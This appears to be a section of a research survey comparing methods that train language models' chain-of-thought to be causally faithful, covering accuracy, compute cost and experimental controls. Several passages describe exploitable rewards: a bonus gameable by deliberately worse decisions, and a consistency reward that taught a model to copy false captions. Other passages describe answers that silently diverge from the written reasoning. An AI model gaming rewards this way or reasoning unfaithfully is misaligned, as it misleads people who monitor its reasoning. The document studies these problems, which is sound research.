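CSR lowers accuracy by up to about one point, FRODO and FRIT report gains, and CASE and the CIR reward roughly match ordinary training. LIFT can lower accuracy a great deal, depending on how much weight its loss gives to correct answers. The extra computing time varies more, from less than a tenth of training time for CSR to a full day of generating data for ten minutes of fine-tuning with LIFT.

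### Accuracy results

The table compares each method with the baseline closest to ordinary training in the same experiment. FRODO's figures are averages over StrategyQA, QuaRel, OpenBookQA and QASC, whose science questions require combining two facts. CASE's figures are averages over ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of biomedical papers.

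| Method | Model | Task | Compared with | Accuracy without the method (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRODO | T5, 770M | Four tasks | Fine-tuning on correct chains | 66.6 | 71.6 | p < 0.05 on each task |
| FRODO | T5, 3B | Four tasks | Fine-tuning on correct chains | 73.7 | 82.9 | p < 0.01 on each task |
| FRODO | Llama-2-7B | Four tasks | Fine-tuning on correct chains | 66.3 | 72.5 | p < 0.05 on each task |
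| FRODO | Mistral-7B | Four tasks | Fine-tuning on correct chains | 75.7 | 79.3 | p < 0.05 on each task |
| CSR | Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 80.5 ± 0.6 | Standard deviation, 3 runs |
| CSR | Llama-2-13B | HotpotQA | Standard fine-tuning | 78.1 ± 1.1 | 77.2 ± 0.8 | Standard deviation, 3 runs |
| CSR | Llama-2-13B | ProofWriter | Standard fine-tuning | 76.8 ± 1.2 | 76.1 ± 0.9 | Standard deviation, 3 runs |
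| CSR | Llama-2-13B | PubMedQA | Standard fine-tuning | 70.8 ± 1.2 | 70.1 ± 0.9 | Standard deviation, 3 runs |
| CASE | Llama-3.1-8B | Four tasks | Fine-tuning on ordinary chains | 75.2 | 77.7 | 1 run, 500 questions per task |
| CASE | Qwen3-8B | Four tasks | Fine-tuning on ordinary chains | 80.8 | 80.1 | 1 run, 500 questions per task |
| CASE | R1-7B | Four tasks | Fine-tuning on ordinary chains | 67.4 | 67.0 | 1 run, 500 questions per task |
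| FRIT | Mistral-7B | GSM8K | No training | 35.0 ± 0.8 | 42.6 ± 1.1 | Standard error, 4 runs |
| FRIT | Mistral-7B | SVAMP | No training | 82.0 ± 1.4 | 82.2 ± 1.4 | Standard error, 4 runs |
| FRIT | Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | No training | 27.4 ± 1.0 | 29.8 ± 1.0 | Standard error, 4 runs |
| FRIT | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | No training | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 96.0 ± 0.5 | Standard error, 4 runs |
| FRIT | Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | No training | 95.5 ± 0.9 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | Standard error, 4 runs |
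| FRIT | Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | No training | 44.0 ± 7.5 | 50.0 ± 7.5 | Standard error, 4 runs |
| LIFT | Mistral-7B | GSM8K | Fine-tuning on answers | 50 | 41 | Roughly ±9 points on each figure |
| LIFT | Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | Fine-tuning on answers | 77 | 84 | Roughly ±7 points on each figure |
| CIR reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Eight puzzles | Outcome reward only | About 30 | About the same | 3 extra runs |

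Paul and colleagues report that FRODO gains 2 to 3 points over fine-tuning, but the average gain in their detailed results is 6.0 points across 16 combinations of model and task. The gains range from 1.4 points for Mistral-7B on OpenBookQA to 17.0 for the larger T5 on StrategyQA. For StrategyQA, they trained FRODO only on questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. If the comparison model's data wasn't filtered the same way, cleaner data may explain part of the 17 points.

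The counterfactual examples seem to account for much of the gain. Removing the counterfactual loss lowered the smaller T5's average accuracy by 3.1 points, while removing DPO lowered it by 1.8. But the counterfactual examples also gave FRODO more training text than the comparison model had.

*CASE* found that FRODO made newer models less accurate than fine-tuning on ordinary chains did, with averages of 70.4% and 74.5% over three models and four tasks. The loss was much larger on a task not used in training. After FRODO training on StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 96.4% to 67.4%, and R1-7B's fell from 85.6% to 56.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on StrategyQA left both models within a point of their original accuracy, so the narrow training data can't explain the drop. Paul and colleagues had found small gains on new tasks, such as a rise from 67.6% to 69.4% on StrategyQA after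 training on OpenBookQA. The newer models start from a much higher accuracy, so it can fall further, and *CASE* kept FRODO's original settings, which may not suit them.

Akter and colleagues also found that CSR lost 0.4 points on Natural Questions, where the model answers from retrieved passages. None of CSR's five losses exceeds the variation between training runs, but their consistency suggests a real loss of about 0.7 points. CSR did better than standard training when the models sampled several chains per problem and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised the CSR model from 80.5% to 85.7% and the standard model from 81.3% to 84.1%, possibly because a model whose answers follow its chains makes more varied mistakes, which a majority vote can outweigh.

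In CASE, training raised average accuracy, while the attention mask lowered it slightly or left it unchanged. Averaged over the 12 combinations, accuracy was 70.3% with neither, 74.9% with training only, 69.4% with the mask only and 74.9% with both. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 74.5%, so nearly all of the gain comes from practice on the tasks. Part of it probably came from learning the expected answer format. Before fine-tuning, R1-7B scored 26.0% on LogiQA, about the same as guessing among four options, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 43.2%.

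One of CASE's best results, 76.6% on StrategyQA with Llama-3.1-8B, is probably a little too high. *CASE* hides 80% of the question partly because that gave the best accuracy. The same model reached only 73.0% with 70% hidden and 73.8% with 90% hidden.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found no lasting difference in accuracy between training with the CIR reward and training with outcome rewards alone. Its main chart shows a small advantage for outcome rewards alone at the end of training. To check this, the Stanford group trained with CIR three more times, sampled eight answers per question, and found that the final accuracy matched the baseline. However, the group used a CIR weight of 0.8 in these runs, not the recommended 1.0. Accuracy also improved faster early in training with outcome rewards alone.

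The eight puzzles were an easy test of whether CIR harms accuracy, because the models barely used their reasoning on them and so had little accuracy to lose. CIR matched outcome rewards at about 30% accuracy, which is a modest achievement because fine-tuning on larger sets of expert chains before reinforcement learning brought final accuracy to roughly 50 to 63%. In *CRoS*, where the model already wrote long chains, the CIR reward lowered accuracy on unseen tasks.

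### What explains FRIT's gains?

In *FRIT*, Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) report higher accuracy for both models on all three tasks, including a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. They attribute the gains to the reasoning's greater influence, because both chains in each pair have the same answer.

Their results give this explanation little support. Qwen3-8B gained 4.6 points on GSM8K, but the share of its steps that affected the answer hardly changed. In each FRIT pair, the rejected chain is the model's first attempt with one random step replaced by an unrelated fact. A simpler explanation may be that learning to avoid such steps improves accuracy on its own, as training against corrupted digits did in PORT.

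Training may also have made the answers easier to score. Before FRIT, Mistral got 27.4% on StrategyQA, where random guessing would get about 50%. An answer counted as correct only if a separate language model judged, with more than 90% confidence, that it meant the same as the reference answer. This test probably rejected many answers for their wording. If FRIT made the wording more regular, measured accuracy would rise even if the model solved no more problems.

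### LIFT without correct answers

LIFT's experiments compare full, half and zero weight on correct answers in the training loss. Full weight is the paper's default. At zero weight, the model trains only on the reasoning that follows a corrupted step. Each cell below gives the dependence score from the regeneration test, then the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Task | Zero weight | Half weight | Full weight |
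|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 2.29 / 24.1 | 1.86 / 43.3 | 1.72 / 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.83 / 65.8 | 0.78 / 76.7 | 0.72 / 84.2 |
| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 2.69 / 56.7 | 2.23 / 63.3 | 2.01 / 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 3.14 / 39.2 | 1.81 / 81.7 | 1.33 / 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 1.02 / 60.0 | 0.45 / 90.0 | 0.45 / 90.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 2.02 / 65.0 | 1.03 / 95.8 | 0.98 / 95.0 |
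| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 1.40 / 76.7 | 1.36 / 85.8 | 1.12 / 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.66 / 83.3 | 0.54 / 90.0 | 0.58 / 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 1.24 / 86.7 | 1.02 / 86.7 | 0.91 / 93.3 |

(The paper's text gives Qwen3-8B's half-weight results on GSM8K as 86.7% and 1.33, but its table shows that these belong to the full weight.)

Half weight recovers most of the lost accuracy. Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy rises from 62% at zero weight to 79% at half and 82% at full, while the dependence score falls from 1.70 to 1.23 and 1.09. Swaroop and colleagues describe the weight as a way to choose between accuracy and faithfulness, so someone who wants the most transparent reasoning could accept lower accuracy for a higher dependence score.

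But the loss of ability may be raising the score, since models depend more on their reasoning when they can't answer without it. The table is consistent with this. When the correct answers were removed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by at least 30 points on every task, and its scores more than doubled. In the other six rows, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 18 points, and the scores rose by 13 to 36%.

To help separate these explanations, one could compare scores only on questions that the model answers correctly at both zero and full weight. If the gap disappeared, the higher average would come from questions the model could no longer solve. One could also damage the model's arithmetic in some unrelated way and see whether its score rises too.

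Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy at full weight, even though Mistral fell from 50% to 41% on GSM8K. The test may have been too small to detect a change of this size. Every accuracy figure in the table above is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests 120 questions per task. If the comparison model answered the same number, the two models got 60 and 49 questions right. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 3, so the result doesn't rule out a large loss.

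With so few questions, small differences between half and full weight also mean little. For example, Mistral's better result at half weight on GSM8K is a difference of three questions.

The amount of training may also have contributed to Mistral's loss of accuracy. The comparison model trained on 3,000 examples with correct answers, while LIFT drew its training data from 1,000 questions.

### Where a loss or a gain could come from

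Training a model to base its answer on its reasoning steps can lower accuracy by stopping it from correcting its own mistakes or checking its steps against the question. It can also raise accuracy by stopping the model from reasoning correctly and then giving a different answer.

Let e be the share of chains that contain a serious mistake, c the share of sound chains that the model follows to the correct answer, and r the share of mistaken chains after which it still answers correctly. Then

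accuracy = (1 − e) · c + e · r

Suppose that e is 0.20, c is 0.95 and r is 0.25. Accuracy is 0.76 + 0.05, or 81%. If training raises c to 1 and lowers r to 0.05, accuracy is 0.80 + 0.01, which is also 81%. Total accuracy can therefore stay the same even when training greatly changes how the model reaches its answers, and this could be true of CASE or the CIR reward.

The formula also shows why CSR might reduce accuracy so little. A model that makes few mistakes has few to repair, so losing the ability to repair them barely lowers its accuracy. The drop should be larger on harder problems, where e is higher. In the example, doubling e to 0.40 gives an accuracy of 67% before training and 62% after.

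Training can also lower e, either because the model learns to write fewer idle steps and more useful ones or because it gets more practice on the task. To separate these causes, we need a control model trained with the same number of questions, chains and updates but no altered reasoning. CASE comes close to this by comparing its method with ordinary fine-tuning, and finds almost no difference in average accuracy. For FRIT, the control could keep the rejected chains and replace each preferred chain with the model's unscreened first attempt. If accuracy rose as much with this control as with FRIT, the causal test would not be the reason for the gain.

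Accuracy alone can't separate e, c and r. To measure them separately, researchers could check the model's own reasoning chains for mistakes before and after training, then count how often sound and mistaken chains lead to correct answers. Testing on unfamiliar tasks would show whether a gain extends beyond the kind of question used in training.

### Computing time

Nearly all of LIFT's computing time goes to generating training data. For Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, generating about 1,000 examples took roughly 24 hours on one high-end GPU, or nearly a minute and a half per example, and fine-tuning on them took ten minutes. Qwen3-4B needed ten hours of generation and six minutes of fine-tuning. Generation is slow because every step needs its own continuation.

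Testing also takes a lot of computing time. Scoring one model on one task took four to five hours, so the nine combinations used about 40 of the project's roughly 100 GPU-hours. FRIT repeats its data generation in every round, and Swaroop and colleagues say its greatest drawback is the amount of computation it needs.

Akter and colleagues report that CSR adds 8.7% to training time. On GSM8K, it took 147 GPU-hours, compared with 135 for standard fine-tuning. CSR limits the increase by starting with ordinary training and applying the extra loss to only some of the tokens. Applying it to every token from the beginning took 259 GPU-hours and raised sensitivity from 85.1% to 86.2%.

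The 8.7% figure may understate how much longer a complete run takes. CSR needed an average of 2.8 passes through the data to converge, while standard fine-tuning needed 2.3. If each pass also takes 8.7% longer, training to convergence takes about a third more time. The averages vary by about half a pass, so this is only a rough estimate.

The CIR reward requires extra forward passes throughout reinforcement learning. With 20,000 questions, eight attempts at each and ten cuts per attempt, training on one puzzle requires computing 1.6 million answer probabilities. Processing each shortened chain separately would mean processing about 5.5 times the length of the full chain, plus the question ten times. Storing the model's internal states avoids most of this work, because the chain can be processed once and the answer added at each cut. The model also processes existing text in parallel, which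 is much faster than generating it token by token.

The SR reward instead needs two calls to GPT-4o-mini for every attempt. The Stanford group halved the number of attempts per question to four, but still needed 160,000 calls per puzzle. They could not afford to repeat the SR runs with different random seeds, so the evidence that SR preserves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that CIR does.

Some methods also make the model slower to answer after training. On ARC-Easy with Llama-3.1-8B, *CASE* measured 3.1 seconds per question for the untrained model, 4.6 for CASE and 13.7 for FRODO, which has to run two models. *CASE* attributes its slowdown to the attention mask, but a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning and no mask took 4.8 seconds. A more likely cause is that the models write longer reasoning chains after training.

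## Do models learn to use what the steps say, or only to react to changes?

In *Why2Speak*, Shreya Mendi and Brinnae Bent had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They rewarded the model for decisions that changed when its reasoning changed, but their tests showed no sign that it relied more on the reasoning's content.

The conversations are synthetic, and speaking is right at only about 13% of the decision points. Qwen3-8B can decide with or without written reasoning. Without it, the untrained model spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With it, the model spoke in only 23.2% of those cases, but it also stayed silent in 57.9% of the cases where it should have spoken. These results show that the presence of reasoning affects the model's decisions, but it is harder to establish whether the content does.

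### A bonus for decisions that change

The reward for each attempt is

reward = correct · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

The term correct is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The term dep is 1 if the decision after the complete reasoning differs from the decision after truncated reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 1.3 or 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

Mendi and Bent score decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to speaking and silence. The untrained model scored 0.536, a model trained only for correct decisions scored 0.520, and a model trained with the bonus scored 0.500. A model trained with a variant of the bonus that compared complete reasoning with empty reasoning scored 0.549. These differences are no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training.

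To measure how much the untrained model's decisions depend on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning in half, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Using neutral filler of matching length instead changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, and the model also speaks when it has no reasoning at all. Disrupting the format seems to return it to that default behavior.

The difference between the two rates, 0.126, is their "dependence gap", which they interpret as the effect of keeping half of the real reasoning. That interpretation is right only if the filler replaced all the reasoning, as one passage of the paper states. According to another passage, the filler replaced only the removed half. In that case, both conditions contain the same real reasoning, and the gap measures the harm done by the filler.

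They trained three models with each reward, using different random seeds:

| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.126 |
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Correct decisions with the bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

All six trained models have a smaller gap than the untrained model. The average gap is larger with the bonus than without it, but the difference of 0.056 is about as large as its standard error, so the bonus may have prevented some loss of dependence or may have done nothing. Each gap is statistically significant on its own, so a researcher who ran each reward only once could have reported a large benefit (from the two second runs) or a harm (from the two third runs).

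Another audit used probes, simple classifiers that predict the decision from the model's internal state. Before the reasoning began, a probe scored 0.664, where 0.5 is chance, and a classifier given only the conversation text scored 0.631. The probe's score stayed near 0.664 for the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. Neither reward noticeably changed this pattern. The untrained model already seemed to form its decision while reasoning, which may have left little for the bonus to improve.

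### Why the bonus failed

Mendi and Bent's main explanation is that a model can come to depend on having some reasoning text without depending on its content. A model that speaks whenever its reasoning looks incomplete gets the bonus every time it correctly stays silent, whatever the reasoning contains. Because there are only two possible decisions, the model gets the bonus only when it is right with its full reasoning and wrong without it. It can therefore increase its bonus by making worse decisions when its reasoning is interrupted, much as a model can raise a truncation score by withholding its conclusion.

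This shows that the reward was easy to exploit, but not that the model exploited it. If it had, its decisions should have changed more often under truncation, but Mendi and Bent report no improvement in the quantity they targeted.

A missing learning signal fits that result better. Under GRPO, if all eight attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happened in about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts. The bonus can't help when all eight decisions are wrong, because every reward is 0.

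When all eight attempts are right, even a small bonus can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts earn 1.3 and six earn 1, the mean is 1.075 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. A bonus of 0.03 instead of 0.3 would give the same advantages.

Mendi and Bent tried to increase the signal by raising the sampling temperature, doubling the number of attempts and training for longer. The share of groups with no signal fell to about 3 in 16, but the decisions didn't improve. They measured only decision quality, so the run does not show whether a stronger signal would have increased dependence.

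### CSR's tests for superficial tricks

Akter and colleagues had a related worry that CSR's operator swaps might teach the model a rule about one symbol, such as ignoring every plus sign, so they compared training with different kinds of edit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed when they altered the chain.

| Training | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 22.4 | 25.1 |
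| CSR, fixed operator swaps | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| CSR, varied operator swaps | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| CSR, learned editor | 85.1 | 84.6 |

They describe the last row as "genuine faithfulness" and rate its resistance to tricks as high, but the table reports only the sensitivity score, with no separate measure of resistance. Models trained on more varied edits changed their answers more often, but a model that had learned a broader trick would do the same. Variety alone doesn't explain the ranking either, because the random swaps in their other comparison reached only 61.2% on GSM8K, less than the fixed swaps here.

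Their test with kinds of edit not seen in training is more informative. After training on edits to arithmetic operators, the model changed 71.4% of its answers when comparison signs were altered and 64.2% when "all" was swapped for "some". On HotpotQA, after training on swapped names, the model changed 76.8% of its answers when words about time were altered and 73.5% when causal connectives were altered. Models with standard fine-tuning changed at most 18.2% of their answers in these tests.

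This rules out a trick tied to one symbol, but not a general one, such as giving a different answer whenever the reasoning contains a mistake. The result for "all" and "some" is a little suspicious. If a chain about Tom is edited so that he sold some of his apples instead of all of them, the edit doesn't determine a new number. A model that changes its answer anyway has reacted to the edit, but it can't have calculated its new answer from the altered word.

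Akter and colleagues also made edits that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and synonyms. On PubMedQA, the share of correct answers that stayed the same rose from 65.8% with standard fine-tuning to 86.2% with CSR. On HotpotQA, it rose from 78.2% to 94.3% for paraphrases. The paper's definition of this measure, Semantic Input Similarity, doesn't specify what they edited, and the name suggests that it may have been the question. If they edited the reasoning, the model trained with CSR doesn't react to every change in wording. But a model that only reacts to mistakes would also keep its answer, because a paraphrase contains no mistake.

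Editing an irrelevant operator would expose such a model, because the edit introduces a mistake that shouldn't affect the answer. CSR does poorly on this test, changing nearly half its answers in the GSM8K cases where the operator had no causal role. In their own analysis of 2,847 failures, Akter and colleagues attribute 32.1% to shortcuts that remained after training.

### Following a change or merely reacting to it

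A sensitivity score counts any change in the answer, including a random one, so a high score doesn't show that the model follows what its reasoning says. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), swapping key words in the reasoning noticeably lowered accuracy, but the model gave the wrong answer that the swapped words indicated only about 6 to 8% of the time.

CSR's best evidence that models use what the steps say is an example in which the model answers 28 after a line is altered to read 20 + 8 = 12. The number 28 appears nowhere in the chain, so the model must have recalculated the line. Counting how often the new answer is the one the altered step implies would show whether this example is typical, but Akter and colleagues' main score does not include that count.

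Even a model that follows the altered text may be using only the end of it. *The Last Word Often Wins* made edits similar to CSR's, swapping operators and adding one to numbers, in the last third of correct GSM8K solutions. These edits lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the solutions ended by stating the answer, but by 4 points with only that closing statement removed.

In another test, the reasoning was correct but the stated answer was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 1%. Most training methods discussed here used models in the size range where this copying is most common. CSR's editor also tended to change late steps in mathematics. Removing the final line and altering an early step would test whether the trained model uses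 the rest of its reasoning.

However, models don't always copy a stated answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, removing every sentence that declared an answer changed the result on LogiQA by only about half a percentage point.

### Should a good reasoner follow a planted error?

Suppose an experimenter changes the first step about Tom's apples to 20 + 8 = 28. The model can continue from 28 to 84, or it can use the fact that Tom gave apples away and answer 36. Answering 36 is better reasoning, but a reward for changed answers counts it as a failure. Training on such a reward could teach a model to accept false steps. Akter and colleagues count 19.3% of CSR's failures as cases where an edit produced nonsense and the model disregarded it, though that is often the right response.

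Models could use what reasoning steps say before anyone trained them to do so. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted wrong numbers in correct solutions to math word problems and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B continue. All three recovered the correct answer more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the planted error appeared twice. These are old models, but their recovery already depended on how strongly the text indicated an error.

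LIFT's training data exclude this behaviour almost entirely. Swaroop and colleagues sample the Qwen models' continuations at a high temperature, which makes a return to the original answer less likely. (They use a temperature of only 0.2 for Mistral.) Their filter for low-scoring chains then removes most of the recoveries that still occur.

Suppose a model writes ten continuations after the planted step 143 − 61 = 82. Five correct the step and reach 36, two ignore it and reach 36, and three reach other numbers. If 36 is still as probable as before in the first seven, the filter keeps only the last three. It discards continuations that openly correct the error, such as one containing "that isn't right, Tom has 12 left", along with those that ignore it.

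LIFT appends correct answers to some of the higher-scoring chains, which teaches the model only to return silently to 36. This is the least useful kind of recovery for someone reading the chain.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the test measures whether a model relies on its reasoning steps, not whether it is wise to do so. A person who monitors a model's reasoning needs to know whether the answer follows from it, and if a model answers 84 after reading 28, it does. This is a good defence of the test but a weaker one of the training, because rewarding a model for following a false step, unlike only measuring whether it does, makes it follow false steps more often.

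A model can write out its correction when it recovers from an error. Yee and colleagues distinguish recoveries in which the model names the error from those in which it silently returns to the right answer. If the model writes "he gives away 8, so he has 12 left" and answers 36, a reader can see why, and the answer may well depend on the new sentence. An experimenter can test this by altering the correction too. When Yee and colleagues told the models to notice and fix mistakes, recoveries that named the error became more common in all three models, and silent ones generally became rarer.

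Training could therefore penalise an unchanged answer only when the model has written no correction. This requires a reliable way to recognise corrections. In 2024, Yee and colleagues couldn't get a language model to recognise them accurately and labelled the responses by hand. A current model would probably do much better.

Learning to correct itself openly also requires that the model have room to write after the altered step. LIFT's models do, since they continue from that step. CSR, FRODO and CASE require the answer immediately after the altered chain, so the model can only make corrections silently, and their losses can't teach it to write them out.

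It is less clear how often models silently repair their own mistakes. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such repairs in unedited reasoning and found none, except where the model had probably seen the question in training. Silent repair may therefore happen mainly when errors are planted, which would make training against it less valuable.

A third reply is that the training objective can include a term for correct answers. *Why2Speak* and *CRoS* give their bonus only when the answer is correct, and CSR keeps its ordinary loss on the original chain. This stops a model from earning a reward for reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. But these terms apply only to answers that follow intact reasoning, so a model can satisfy them and still accept any error inserted into its reasoning.

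### A reward for consistency that taught copying

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by starting their reasoning with a false statement about the image. The models that best kept their accuracy also contradicted their written reasoning most often, resisting the error in their answers without correcting it in the reasoning.

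Four closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted the misleading text better than the open models did, and their answers were more consistent with their reasoning. They often acknowledged the misleading text and sometimes corrected it openly. A model can therefore resist errors and still give an answer that matches its reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because the experimenters could write the false statement directly into the open models' reasoning but could only instruct the closed models to begin with it.

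Zhao, Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. With a reward for correct answers, accuracy rose but consistency generally fell. They tried two remedies:

- **Augmented data.** They added a caption or an opening thought to 40% of the questions. Half of these additions were true and half were false. This made the model better at resisting false captions but didn't stop the fall in consistency.
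- **A consistency reward.** A correct answer earned credit only if another language model judged that it matched the reasoning. This kept answers and reasoning together.

Training with both remedies became unstable and often collapsed. In one example, the question asks what lies between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and a false caption says celery sticks. The model trained only on augmented data wrote its own description of the image and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both remedies copied the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". In another example, the same model answered "right" to a yes-or-no question.

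The rewards explain how this can happen. Half the additions are true, so a model that always copies them is correct half the time and always consistent, for an average reward of 0.5. Suppose a model that examines the image is correct 70% of the time, but its reasoning matches its answer in only 65% of those correct cases. The consistency condition lowers its average reward from 0.7 to 0.46, which makes copying the better strategy.

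Zhao, Shah and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean only that the answer matches the reasoning, so their reward doesn't test causal dependence. But a model that copies its answer from its reasoning would also do well on many causal tests. The answer "celery sticks" may depend completely on the sentence before it, and altering that sentence might well change the answer, even though the reasoning has lost its connection to the image.

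### Controls for a sound experiment

The first control is filler that matches the real reasoning in everything except content. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces the reasoning with padding of the same length, because deleting it would change the structure of the text as well as its content. But padding is unusual text, and *Why2Speak* shows that neutral filler can disrupt a model more than a gap does. Reasoning borrowed from a different problem, with the same length and format, would be a closer match. Comparing reasoning that is half real and half borrowed with reasoning that is entirely borrowed would isolate the effect of the real half.

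Experimenters also need edits that should not change the answer. Some should preserve the meaning of a step, and others should introduce a mistake that doesn't affect the result. By using these along with edits that should change the answer, experimenters can distinguish models that look the same on a single sensitivity score. The table shows what four hypothetical models would answer about Tom's apples. The original answer is 36.

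| Altered reasoning | Follows the steps | Reacts to any change | Reacts to mistakes | Copies the last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 8 = 28; 2 × 28 = 56; 28 + 56 = 84 | 84 | Not 36 | Not 36 | 84 |
| The same false chain without its last step | 84 | Not 36 | Not 36 | 56 |
| Original chain, reworded | 36 | Not 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Original chain after the remark that 5 + 3 = 9 | 36 | Not 36 | Not 36 | 36 |

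All four models would score perfectly on a test that used only the first row and counted changed answers. A model that openly corrects the false chain would answer 36 in every row, so the experimenter also has to read what it writes.

The test should include kinds of intervention that the training didn't use. CSR's unseen edits are a good start, but they still change a word or symbol and leave a contradiction. A model trained on contradictions should also be tested on coherent false chains, and a model trained on planted facts should be tested on chains with missing steps. It also helps to block a suspected trick directly. The stricter sufficiency score, for example, removes restatements of the question. *The Last Word Often Wins* also recommends measuring accuracy on the question alone, noting where the chain states the answer, and altering every part of the chain.

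Finally, the experiment needs several training runs with different seeds. CSR's rise of about 60 points is far larger than the variation between its three runs, so three were enough. Smaller effects need many more runs. Zhao, Shah and colleagues found that the seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data. LIFT's margins of error seem to reflect only differences between test questions, so they don't show how much its gains would vary between training runs.

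A rough estimate based on the six runs in *Why2Speak* is that an experiment would need about 23 runs with each of the paper's two rewards to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them. This assumes that the true difference is 0.056 and that runs vary as much as those six did. At two to three hours per run, the experiment would take roughly 90 to 140 hours of training.
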